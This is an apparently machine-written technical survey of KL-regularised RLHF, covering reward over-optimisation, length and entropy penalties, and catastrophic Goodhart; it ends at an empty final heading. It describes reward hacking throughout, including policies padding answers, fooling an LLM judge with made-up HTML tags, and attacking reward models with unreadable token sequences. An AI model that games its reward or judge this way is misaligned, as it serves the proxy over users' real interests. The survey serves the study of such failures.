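# Auxiliary penalty terms in KL-regularised RLHF: effects on reward hacking and output quality

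## Reward, the KL penalty and over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, fit a scoring model to those judgements, and then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The scoring model only approximates what people want, so developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its earlier behaviour. They usually measure this movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive when they differ.

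Many developers add auxiliary terms to this scheme, each with its own coefficient, λ. Examples are penalties on long answers or specific bad habits, and extra losses on other text. Whether such a term helps depends on what the basic scheme already does and where it fails.

### From preferences to a reward

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text from a very large collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on example answers, often written by people, until it replies to prompts instead of continuing them. In reinforcement learning terms, the resulting model is a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. A frozen copy of this model usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, during later training.

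Annotators then compare pairs of answers sampled from the fine-tuned model and pick the better one of each pair. To turn these choices into scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The reward model is a language model whose output layer produces a single number. Developers fit it by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the answer the annotator chose and y_l is the one they rejected. This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the rewards have no natural zero.

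Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The expectation E is over prompts x from a training set and answers y that the policy generates. The score r(x,y) is the proxy reward, a stand-in for true quality. The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward. With β = 0.1, an extra unit of KL improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than 0.1. Some implementations adjust β during training, but many hold it fixed.

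The order of the two policies inside the KL term affects which changes it penalises most. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this "reverse" form gives a large penalty when the new policy assigns substantial probability to answers that are very unlikely under the reference policy, such as gibberish. The penalty is small when the new policy only stops giving some of its old answers, so it can still lose variety.

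### Estimating the penalty from sampled tokens

Nobody can compute the KL term exactly, because the sum would run over every possible answer. Written as an average over the policy's own answers, however, it becomes easy to estimate:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. To estimate the KL divergence, the training program samples an answer from the policy, subtracts the reference policy's log-probability from the policy's for each token, and adds up the differences. If the policy gave a token probability 0.5 and the reference policy gave it 0.25, that token would contribute log 2, or about 0.69. If the probabilities were swapped, it would contribute about −0.69. The estimate from a single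 answer can therefore be negative, although the true divergence never is, and the estimate is only accurate when averaged over many answers.

This simple estimator is called K1. A popular alternative, K3, takes the ratio ρ = π_ref/π for each token and computes ρ − 1 − log ρ. It has the same average as K1, but is never negative and varies less. In the example above, the two tokens would contribute 0.19 and 0.31.

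Developers can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, treating it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, and this choice changes what the policy learns. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) derived the gradients for all four combinations of estimator (K1 or K3) and placement, then trained models with each. When every answer comes from the current policy, only K1 in the reward gives a gradient that is correct on average. K1 in the loss has a gradient that averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty, and several of those runs became unstable. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested. K3 in the loss, the usual arrangement in group-relative training, gave a biased gradient but stable training.

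Of the two stable arrangements, K1 in the reward did better. For Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics problems with β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Two papers that both report "a KL penalty with β = 0.05" may therefore have trained under quite different penalties, which matters when comparing an auxiliary term with "the KL baseline".

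### PPO, group-relative training and DPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the standard algorithm in early RLHF, including OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. It generates answers, scores them, and raises the probability of tokens that led to a better score than expected. A separate value model predicts the final score from each point in the answer, and the difference between the outcome and this prediction is called the advantage. To limit how much any one batch changes the policy, PPO divides each token's new probability by its probability before the update and clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PPO includes the KL penalty in each token's reward before computing advantages, so a token's advantage reflects both the answer's quality and the policy's distance from the reference model.

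Group-relative training does not use a value model. Its best-known version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and sets each answer's advantage to (r − μ)/s, where r is the answer's reward, μ is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation. If two of four answers receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, the first two get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt provide no training signal. Some variants skip the division by s. GRPO applies the KL penalty as a separate, unclipped term in the loss instead of including it in the advantage. A developer can therefore remove the penalty by deleting that term, and no longer needs to keep a reference model in memory.

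Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and samples no answers during training. It starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between two rewards counts, so the awkward Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from pairs of chosen and rejected answers:

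−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The coefficient β has moved inside the loss, where it still governs how far the preferences pull the policy from its reference.

### Over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve what the reward was meant to measure. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring it is expensive because someone has to judge true quality at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for validation, and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They could then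 optimise against a proxy and measure the gold score at any point.

One of their examples shows the effect on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They used best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores for single questions are erratic (at n = 30,000 the score was up again, for an answer about potholes), but the average over many questions followed a smooth curve that rose, peaked and declined.

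Gao and colleagues described these curves in terms of d = √KL, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning the law that fitted best was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gold score relative to the initial policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient. A little calculus puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxy models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so their peaks came later and higher. More comparison data also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. The law cannot hold right at the start, where its slope is infinite, and Gao and colleagues say so.

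They attribute most of the decline to the reward model scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, a reward model may reward length itself, even for answers far longer than any in that data.

### Does the KL penalty help?

Gao and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty coefficient did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, in experiments with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger coefficient made the policy settle at a shorter distance, but along the same curve of gold score against KL, so the penalty in effect worked like early stopping. At a given distance, penalised runs had a higher proxy score with no measurable gain in gold score, which widened the gap between the two. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

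They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's clipping also restrains the policy to some extent, even in the runs without a penalty. The experiment dates from 2022 and used GPT-3-family models.

Later work has supported the finding that output quality rises and then falls as KL grows. The pattern also appears without an explicit reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that models trained with DPO-style methods to summarise Reddit posts peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse as KL grew.

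How far a policy can safely move depends on the data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified setting with normally distributed rewards that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where s is the spread of true rewards, K the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point a larger budget buys nothing, and that point moves slowly: ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. They checked the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and a curve in √log M explained 95–99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy models, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth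 is better established than its exact form. The experiments also relied on best-of-n sampling and on reweighting a fixed pool of answers. They describe what an ideal optimiser would reach, and a PPO run may behave differently.

The case for treating the KL penalty as equivalent to early stopping now looks weaker. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models against learned reward models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and stopped every run early according to its win rate in training. If the penalty did nothing beyond early stopping, it should have made little difference. But the 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference answers 52.8% of the time with a tuned KL penalty and 44.2% without one, and smaller models showed gaps in the same direction. This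 evidence is indirect, because the same model, GPT-4.1-Nano, supplied the preferences and judged the results, and the win rates do not compare runs at equal KL. The results therefore do not settle whether the penalty improves quality at a given KL distance.

Constraints other than the KL penalty can apparently improve that curve. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares the KL penalty with a method that keeps the policy to answers resembling the reward model's training data. With that method, the gold score kept rising at distances from the reference policy where it had already started to fall in KL-penalised runs. The paper's explanation is that the answers within a given KL distance of the reference policy are not the same set as the answers the reward model can score reliably.

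### The penalty in current practice

Lambert describes the KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Many developers have dropped it for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or coding. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and Kimi as a model whose developers kept the penalty to keep training stable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, calls removing the penalty common practice and says that doing so led to neither over-optimisation nor instability. *MiMo* (2025), on another reasoning model, says much the same. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports dropping the penalty because a reference model would not fit in the memory of the developers' two graphics processors.

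Ackermann and colleagues also compared two ways of checking answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. One used a rule to check the final answer, and the other used a small language model that was given the correct answer.

| Source of reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
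| Model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. With the judge, the larger policy trained without a penalty performed far worse than before training. In runs of this kind, the policy learned to fool the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. These are small models, and only the 0.5B results average several runs, but the pattern makes sense because a rule that compares final answers is about as accurate on unfamiliar text as on familiar text, whereas a learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those used to train the reward.

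The KL penalty can help even when answers are checkable. Shah and colleagues studied training in which an outdated copy of the policy generates the answers, as happens in large asynchronous systems, and found that a well-implemented KL term stabilised runs that otherwise broke down. The penalty does not fix a bad reward, though. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), the reward was the model's own confidence, with no check on the answers, and the penalty delayed the collapse of training but did not prevent it.

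The KL penalty's basic limitation is that it depends only on the policy and the reference policy, not on which answers are good. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues, it therefore limits the size of a change but not its direction. A policy that learns to pad every answer with pleasant filler and one that learns to correct its mistakes may be equally far from the reference, and so receive the same penalty. Gao and colleagues had already seen policies drift into very long answers where short ones would have been better. An extra term based on word count or the reward model's uncertainty can at least penalise such policies differently. But it also adds a second proxy and a second coefficient, and Lambert observes that many regularisers of this sort appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next.

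## What an extra term does to the optimal policy

For a given reward, reference policy and β, the KL-penalised objective has exactly one optimal policy, given by the formula that DPO is built on. The same formula covers many auxiliary terms, and it shows how such a penalty would change the optimal policy, whether or not training reaches that optimum.

### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt x, the task is to choose probabilities π(y|x) that maximise

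Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) amounts to writing the reward as a logarithm too, r = β log exp(r/β). The two logarithms then merge:

−β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to one. If Z(x) stands for their sum, dividing by it turns the objective into

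β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*), where π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The first part does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at π = π*, so π* is the only optimum.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the result as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) in the role of the likelihood. An answer that is impossible under the reference policy stays impossible whatever its reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, which usually generate images, compares two outputs by their ratio:

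π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] exp( (r₁ − r₂)/β )

Mistakenly rewarding a worse answer by 0.5 more than a better one multiplies the worse answer's odds by 2.7 if β = 0.5, but by 148 if β = 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, where even small reward errors have a large effect.

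The formula describes a target, but PPO and group-relative training only approximate this objective, and a real network cannot set the probability of each answer separately.

### Adding a penalty on outputs

Suppose a developer subtracts λc(x,y) from the reward, where c is some cost that a program can compute from the prompt and the answer, such as the number of tokens. The derivation goes through unchanged with r − λc in place of r:

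π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β )

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", with the normalising constant left out. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) derived this result for a length penalty, built that penalty into DPO, and noted that the same steps work for a general regulariser.

The exponential splits into two factors, exp(r/β) and exp(−λc/β), and we can group the second with the reference policy. Penalising length is therefore equivalent, up to a constant in the objective, to keeping the original reward and measuring KL from a reference policy that already gives long answers less probability, so both have the same optimum.

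Lowering β strengthens the reward and the penalty together, because β divides both. At λ = 0.004 per token, 200 extra tokens reduce the score by 0.8 points. This divides the longer answer's odds by about 5 if β = 0.5, and by almost 3,000 if β = 0.1. To keep the penalty's effect on the reference policy the same, a developer who lowers β must lower λ in proportion. If the developer removes the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on whichever answer has the highest r − λc.

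### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β = 0.5. Answer A is sound, takes 100 tokens and has a reward of 1.0. Answer B is padded to 300 tokens, and the reward model overrates it at 1.6. Answer C is poor and terse, at 20 tokens, and has a reward of 0.4. Without a length penalty, A's weight is 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69, B's is 0.2 × e^3.2 ≈ 4.91 and C's is 0.3 × e^0.8 ≈ 0.67. Dividing each weight by the total gives the second row of the table.

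| Policy | A (sound) | B (padded) | C (terse) | Average length | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 116 | 0 |
| Optimum, λ = 0 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 200 | 0.32 |
| Optimum, λ = 0.004 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 116 | 0.03 |
| Optimum, λ = 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 65 | 0.19 |
| Optimum, λ = 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 35 | 0.63 |

Without a length penalty, the padded answer is the most likely. A penalty of 0.004 per token makes the sound answer the most likely by a wide margin and returns the average length to that of the reference policy. At 0.02, the terse answer becomes the most likely, which is a different failure, and the policy is about twice as far from the reference as with no length penalty.

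Average length and average proxy reward both fall with every increase in λ, so these usual training statistics would not show at which λ the policy starts to get worse. The proxy reward falls from 1.27 to 0.97, 0.73 and 0.51, but the policy improves at the first drop and collapses at the last.

A has the highest penalised score only when λ is between 0.003 and 0.0075. At λ = 0.01, C's score is 0.2 and A's is 0, and A remains more likely than C only because the reference policy gives it more probability. Halving β to 0.25 would make C more likely, by 57% to 43%. So a value of λ that looks acceptable at one β can fail at another, even with the same reward model.

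### When a penalty can repair a reward

Suppose the reward is r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b|y|, where q is true quality, |y| is the length in tokens and b is the bonus that the reward model wrongly gives each token. A penalty of λ per token changes the score to q + (b − λ)|y|. At λ = b the length bias cancels, and the optimal policy is the same as if the reward were q. If b were 0.004 in the example, the true qualities of A, B and C would be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.32, and the row for λ = 0.004 would show that policy. A reward error that is the same for every answer to a prompt does not change the optimal policy, because it cancels in Z(x).

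No value of β can change the optimal policy in the way an extra term does. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly describes the KL penalty as "a last-resort hedge". A length penalty also differs from a stronger KL penalty, since Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the length of their models' answers and the models' KL divergence from the reference.

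A penalty can correct the reward bias exactly only if the bias is linear in the penalised quantity, with the same slope everywhere. Suppose the bonus of 0.004 per token stops growing at 200 tokens. A then receives 0.4 undeserved points, B 0.8 and C 0.08. Correcting the reward difference between A and B requires λ = 0.002, but correcting the difference between A and C requires λ = 0.004, so no single λ corrects both.

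*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) handles nonlinear length bias by training a small model to predict the reward from length alone. The method uses the fitted curve to correct the reward model, and alternates between training the two models. If thorough answers are both longer and better, the curve will also capture some of that real quality, and removing everything that length predicts will penalise thoroughness.

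The slope may also vary by prompt. If the reward model gives 0.006 points per token on essay questions and 0.002 on factual ones, then with a compromise of λ = 0.004 the policy will still pad its essays and make its factual answers too short. And if the reward model actually overrates a confident tone rather than length, a length penalty helps only to the extent that confident answers are longer, and the policy can learn to give short, confident answers instead.

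Estimating b from ordinary answers is also difficult because the optimum depends heavily on answers that are rare before optimisation. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where a small fraction ε of a model's answers are bad and the rest are good. A judging model correctly scores the good answers 0, but gives the bad ones a positive score, γ, when they should get −1. After optimisation, the odds of a bad answer are ε/(1 − ε) × exp(γ/β). With ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and β = 0.1, bad answers rise from 0.1% to 96% of the total. Yet the judge's mean squared error on the original model's answers is only 0.004, so a correction fitted to those answers would hardly reflect the problem.

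They also bound the loss from training on a corrected reward r instead of true quality q, measured on the KL-penalised objective:

loss ≤ (1/2β) × C × Var(q − r)

The variance is computed over the answers that experts labelled to make the correction. C is the largest ratio of an answer's probability, under any policy on the path between the two optima, to its share of the labelled set. It is very large when the labelled set includes few of the answers that training will favour. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore collect labels on outputs from a model already optimised against the judge, with extra weight on its less likely outputs. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, this reduced reward hacking, while the same number of labels on ordinary outputs did not. Their theory assumes that the true and corrected rewards are both close to the judge's, which they say developers usually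 cannot verify.

### Four kinds of term

A penalty on outputs subtracts a fixed amount from each answer's reward. That amount may reflect length, a specific bad habit or the reward model's uncertainty. Whichever it reflects, the optimal policy is the one for the modified reward. Auxiliary terms can also act on the policy's distribution, its parameters or other data.

Terms on the policy's distribution depend on the probabilities it assigns to answers, so the penalty or bonus for a given answer changes as the policy changes. Examples are the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards variety.

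Terms on the parameters include penalties on the squared distance between the model's weights and those of the reference model. They have no comparable formula for the optimal policy, because the probabilities depend on the weights through the whole network. The size of a change in the weights therefore does not determine how many answers change. Gradient regularisation, which Ackermann and colleagues propose, is also a term on the parameters, since it penalises the size of the gradient with respect to the weights.

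Terms on other data ask the policy to stay good at something else. Lambert gives the example of InstructGPT, whose developers added

γ E[log π(z)], with z drawn from the pretraining text

because RLHF had made the model worse on public language benchmarks. If the policy could choose its answers to every prompt separately, such a term would do nothing to the answers on RLHF prompts. It affects them only because the same weights produce both.

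The effect is different when the other data contain answers to the same prompts, as with the likelihood loss on preferred answers that some developers add to DPO. If an answer y makes up a share D(y|x) of the answers to prompt x in that data, the term acts like adding γD(y|x)/π(y|x) to its reward. This bonus grows without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero, so the optimal policy gives every answer in the data a nonzero probability.

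The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, keep the usual reward and add a separate loss against bad answers. In their method, RePULSe, a second language model learns to generate low-scoring answers, and training lowers the policy's log-probability of them. The bad answers approximately follow the distribution π(y|x) exp(−κr(x,y)), suitably normalised, where κ sets how strongly it favours low scores. For exact samples, a line of algebra shows that the average gradient matches that of an ordinary reward minus an output cost of

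w exp(−κr(x,y)) / E[exp(−κr(x,y))], with the average taken over the policy's answers

where w is the weight of the extra loss. In principle, then, a reshaped reward would do the same job. The practical difference lies in sampling, because a policy that improves generates its worst answers less and less often and so has few chances to unlearn them.

In a toy experiment with DistilGPT2 and two-token outputs, standard methods quickly reduced the probability of bad outputs and then stalled. RePULSe kept reducing it at nearly the same average reward. RePULSe also achieved a better trade-off between average return and bad outputs with policies of 135 million and 1 billion parameters. But in those larger experiments, a bad output meant one with a very low score from the reward model, so the results do not show whether the method helps when the reward model is wrong.

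### The optimum with an entropy bonus

The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) log π(y|x), is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. Adding αH(π) to the KL-penalised objective gives

Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x) − (α + β) log π(y|x) ]

The coefficient of log π is now α + β, while log π_ref still has coefficient β. Taking out the factor α + β and repeating the earlier steps yields

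π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/(α+β)) exp( r(x,y)/(α+β) )

The optimal policy with the bonus is the optimal policy without it, raised to the power β/(α + β) and renormalised. Slocum and colleagues derived this by splitting the KL penalty into an entropy part and a cross-entropy part, and they compare the effect to sampling at a higher temperature. The bonus flattens the distribution over whole answers, whereas ordinary temperature flattens the distribution over each token.

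An entropy bonus never changes the ranking of the answers. In the three-answer example with no length penalty, setting α = 0.5 changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.40, 0.53 and 0.07 to 0.39, 0.45 and 0.16. The padded answer, B, still comes first, and most of the probability it loses goes to the poor answer, C. The bonus can keep a policy from putting all its probability on an exploit, but it cannot make the policy prefer a better answer.

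The main purpose of the extra term, weighted by α, is to keep the policy's answers in proportion to raters' preferences. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the reference policy considers equally likely, the KL-penalised optimum at β = 0.1 produces that answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues show that setting α + β = 1 restores the 80:20 split, apart from the influence of the reference policy.

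The flattening also makes nonsense more likely, because nonsense is rare under the reference policy but takes a huge number of forms. Suppose a million nonsense answers have a combined reference probability of 0.001, and two good answers split the rest. With α = β and equal rewards, the policy would weight each answer by the square root of its reference probability, and nonsense would make up about 96% of its output. If α + β = 1, the good answers would need a reward lead of just over 3 points to make up half the output. Slocum and colleagues accordingly got their best results with settings between the ordinary KL penalty and full proportionality.

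### Catastrophic Goodhart

The formula for the optimum assumes that Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where it is infinite. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, as it does for power laws and lognormal distributions. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, Z(x) is infinite at every β, and the objective has no maximum.

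In that case, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If true utility is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change its average, so these policies are no better than the reference despite their high scores. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

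The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of answers scoring above t from its original tiny value p(t) to m/t, for some constant m. A share m/t of the answers now scores at least t, which adds about m or more to the average. The KL cost is at most about

(m/t) log(1/p(t))

With a heavy tail, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases. For example, let p(t) = 1/t³ and m = 10. At t = 1,000, the policy produces an extreme answer 1% of the time, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 answers, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003, and the average still rises by at least 10. With the exponential tail p(t) = e^(−t), the same change requires a KL divergence of about 10 however large t is.

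Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models. Because the tokens fully determine a text and the reward depends only on the finished text, they can reweight whole answers by their reward and then find token-by-token probabilities that reproduce the new distribution.

The result reverses when the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. If utility also has a light tail but no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens towards zero, even though some of the increase in reward comes from error.

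The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL both keep growing, which would leave room for real gains. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget, arguing that once the proxy reward is large, a policy gains more by giving up quality to make its hacks more extreme than by hacking less often.

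They also tested how heavy-tailed the scores of real reward models are. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with both a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, then used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences sampled from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal for Pythia on random text and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous but compatible with a light tail.

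Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL and raise the reward by less than 0.03. However, the two models tested were fairly small and date from before mid-2024, and a stronger search might have found a worse case. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

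Light tails do not rule out over-optimisation either. Gao and colleagues clearly observed it, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that their independence assumption fails in practice, because text that exploits a reward model tends to be bad. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among mediocre answers. Selecting for very high scores then yields mediocre answers whose errors happened to raise their scores, even though every tail is light.

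Bounding the reward of each answer rules out the catastrophic case. If all rewards lie within a range of width W, a policy at divergence KL from the reference can gain at most W√(KL/2) in average reward, so a negligible KL allows only a negligible gain. Ordinary reward hacking remains possible. With W = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum can still multiply the odds of one answer over another by 22,000, which is enough for the rare bad outputs in the example by Dandapanthula and colleagues to dominate the policy's output.

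The bound must also apply to the reward for each answer, not to the average reward. If training maximises a capped function of the average, a policy can reach the cap through rare answers with extreme rewards while adding almost no KL divergence, and training then gives it no incentive to improve anything else. Clipping also introduces an error where real value is heavy-tailed. In Kwa and colleagues' example, clipped rewards give a trading system no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

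Another option is to replace the KL divergence with one that reacts more strongly to large changes in probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is

D₂(π‖π_ref) = log E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π

KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, while D₂ averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm. In the power-law example at t = 1,000,000, the policy with a KL of 0.0003 has a D₂ of about 18. Under a limit on D₂, the optimal policy is usually proportional to π_ref(y|x) max(r(x,y) − s, 0) for some threshold s, so an answer's weight grows in proportion to its reward above s instead of exponentially.

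Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavy by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these rewards and judged it with a stronger reward model. The stronger model's scores for the policy rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. The pattern was similar in a second experiment, where a policy learned to attack a reward model with token sequences that need not be readable.

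All these runs used the same coefficient, β = 1. The Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty for the same change in policy, which may explain part of their stability.

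## Length penalties on answers scored by a reward model

Language models usually give longer answers after RLHF. Some of the extra text is useful, but much of it results from reward models giving longer answers higher scores. Length is easy to count, so developers have often tried to correct this bias with a penalty. The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward model's score. Others multiply the score by a length factor or adjust the advantage. Developers of reasoning models also penalise long chains of thought.

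### Why reward models favour long answers

Annotators choose the longer of two answers somewhat more often than the shorter one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three preference datasets and found that the longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), 59.6% in Stack (StackExchange answers ranked by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (dialogue with computer-generated preferences).

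Reward models trained on these data exaggerated the preference for length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, reward and length had an average correlation of 0.55 on Stack, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.72 on WebGPT, whose labels had the weakest preference for length of the three.

Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. Annotators had usually preferred the longer answer in pairs where the model confidently agreed with their label, and the shorter answer where it confidently disagreed. The other reasons for people's choices are apparently harder to learn. On WebGPT, the finished reward model agreed with the annotators 61.5% of the time, only six percentage points more than always picking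 the longer answer would.

Balancing the data does not reliably solve the problem. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. This eliminated the positive correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Newer reward models still have a length bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between reward and length for a standard reward model on RM-Bench, a common test set. The best correction it compares reduced this only to 0.47. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 even in reward models whose developers had tried to remove length bias.

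### Length and the gains from PPO

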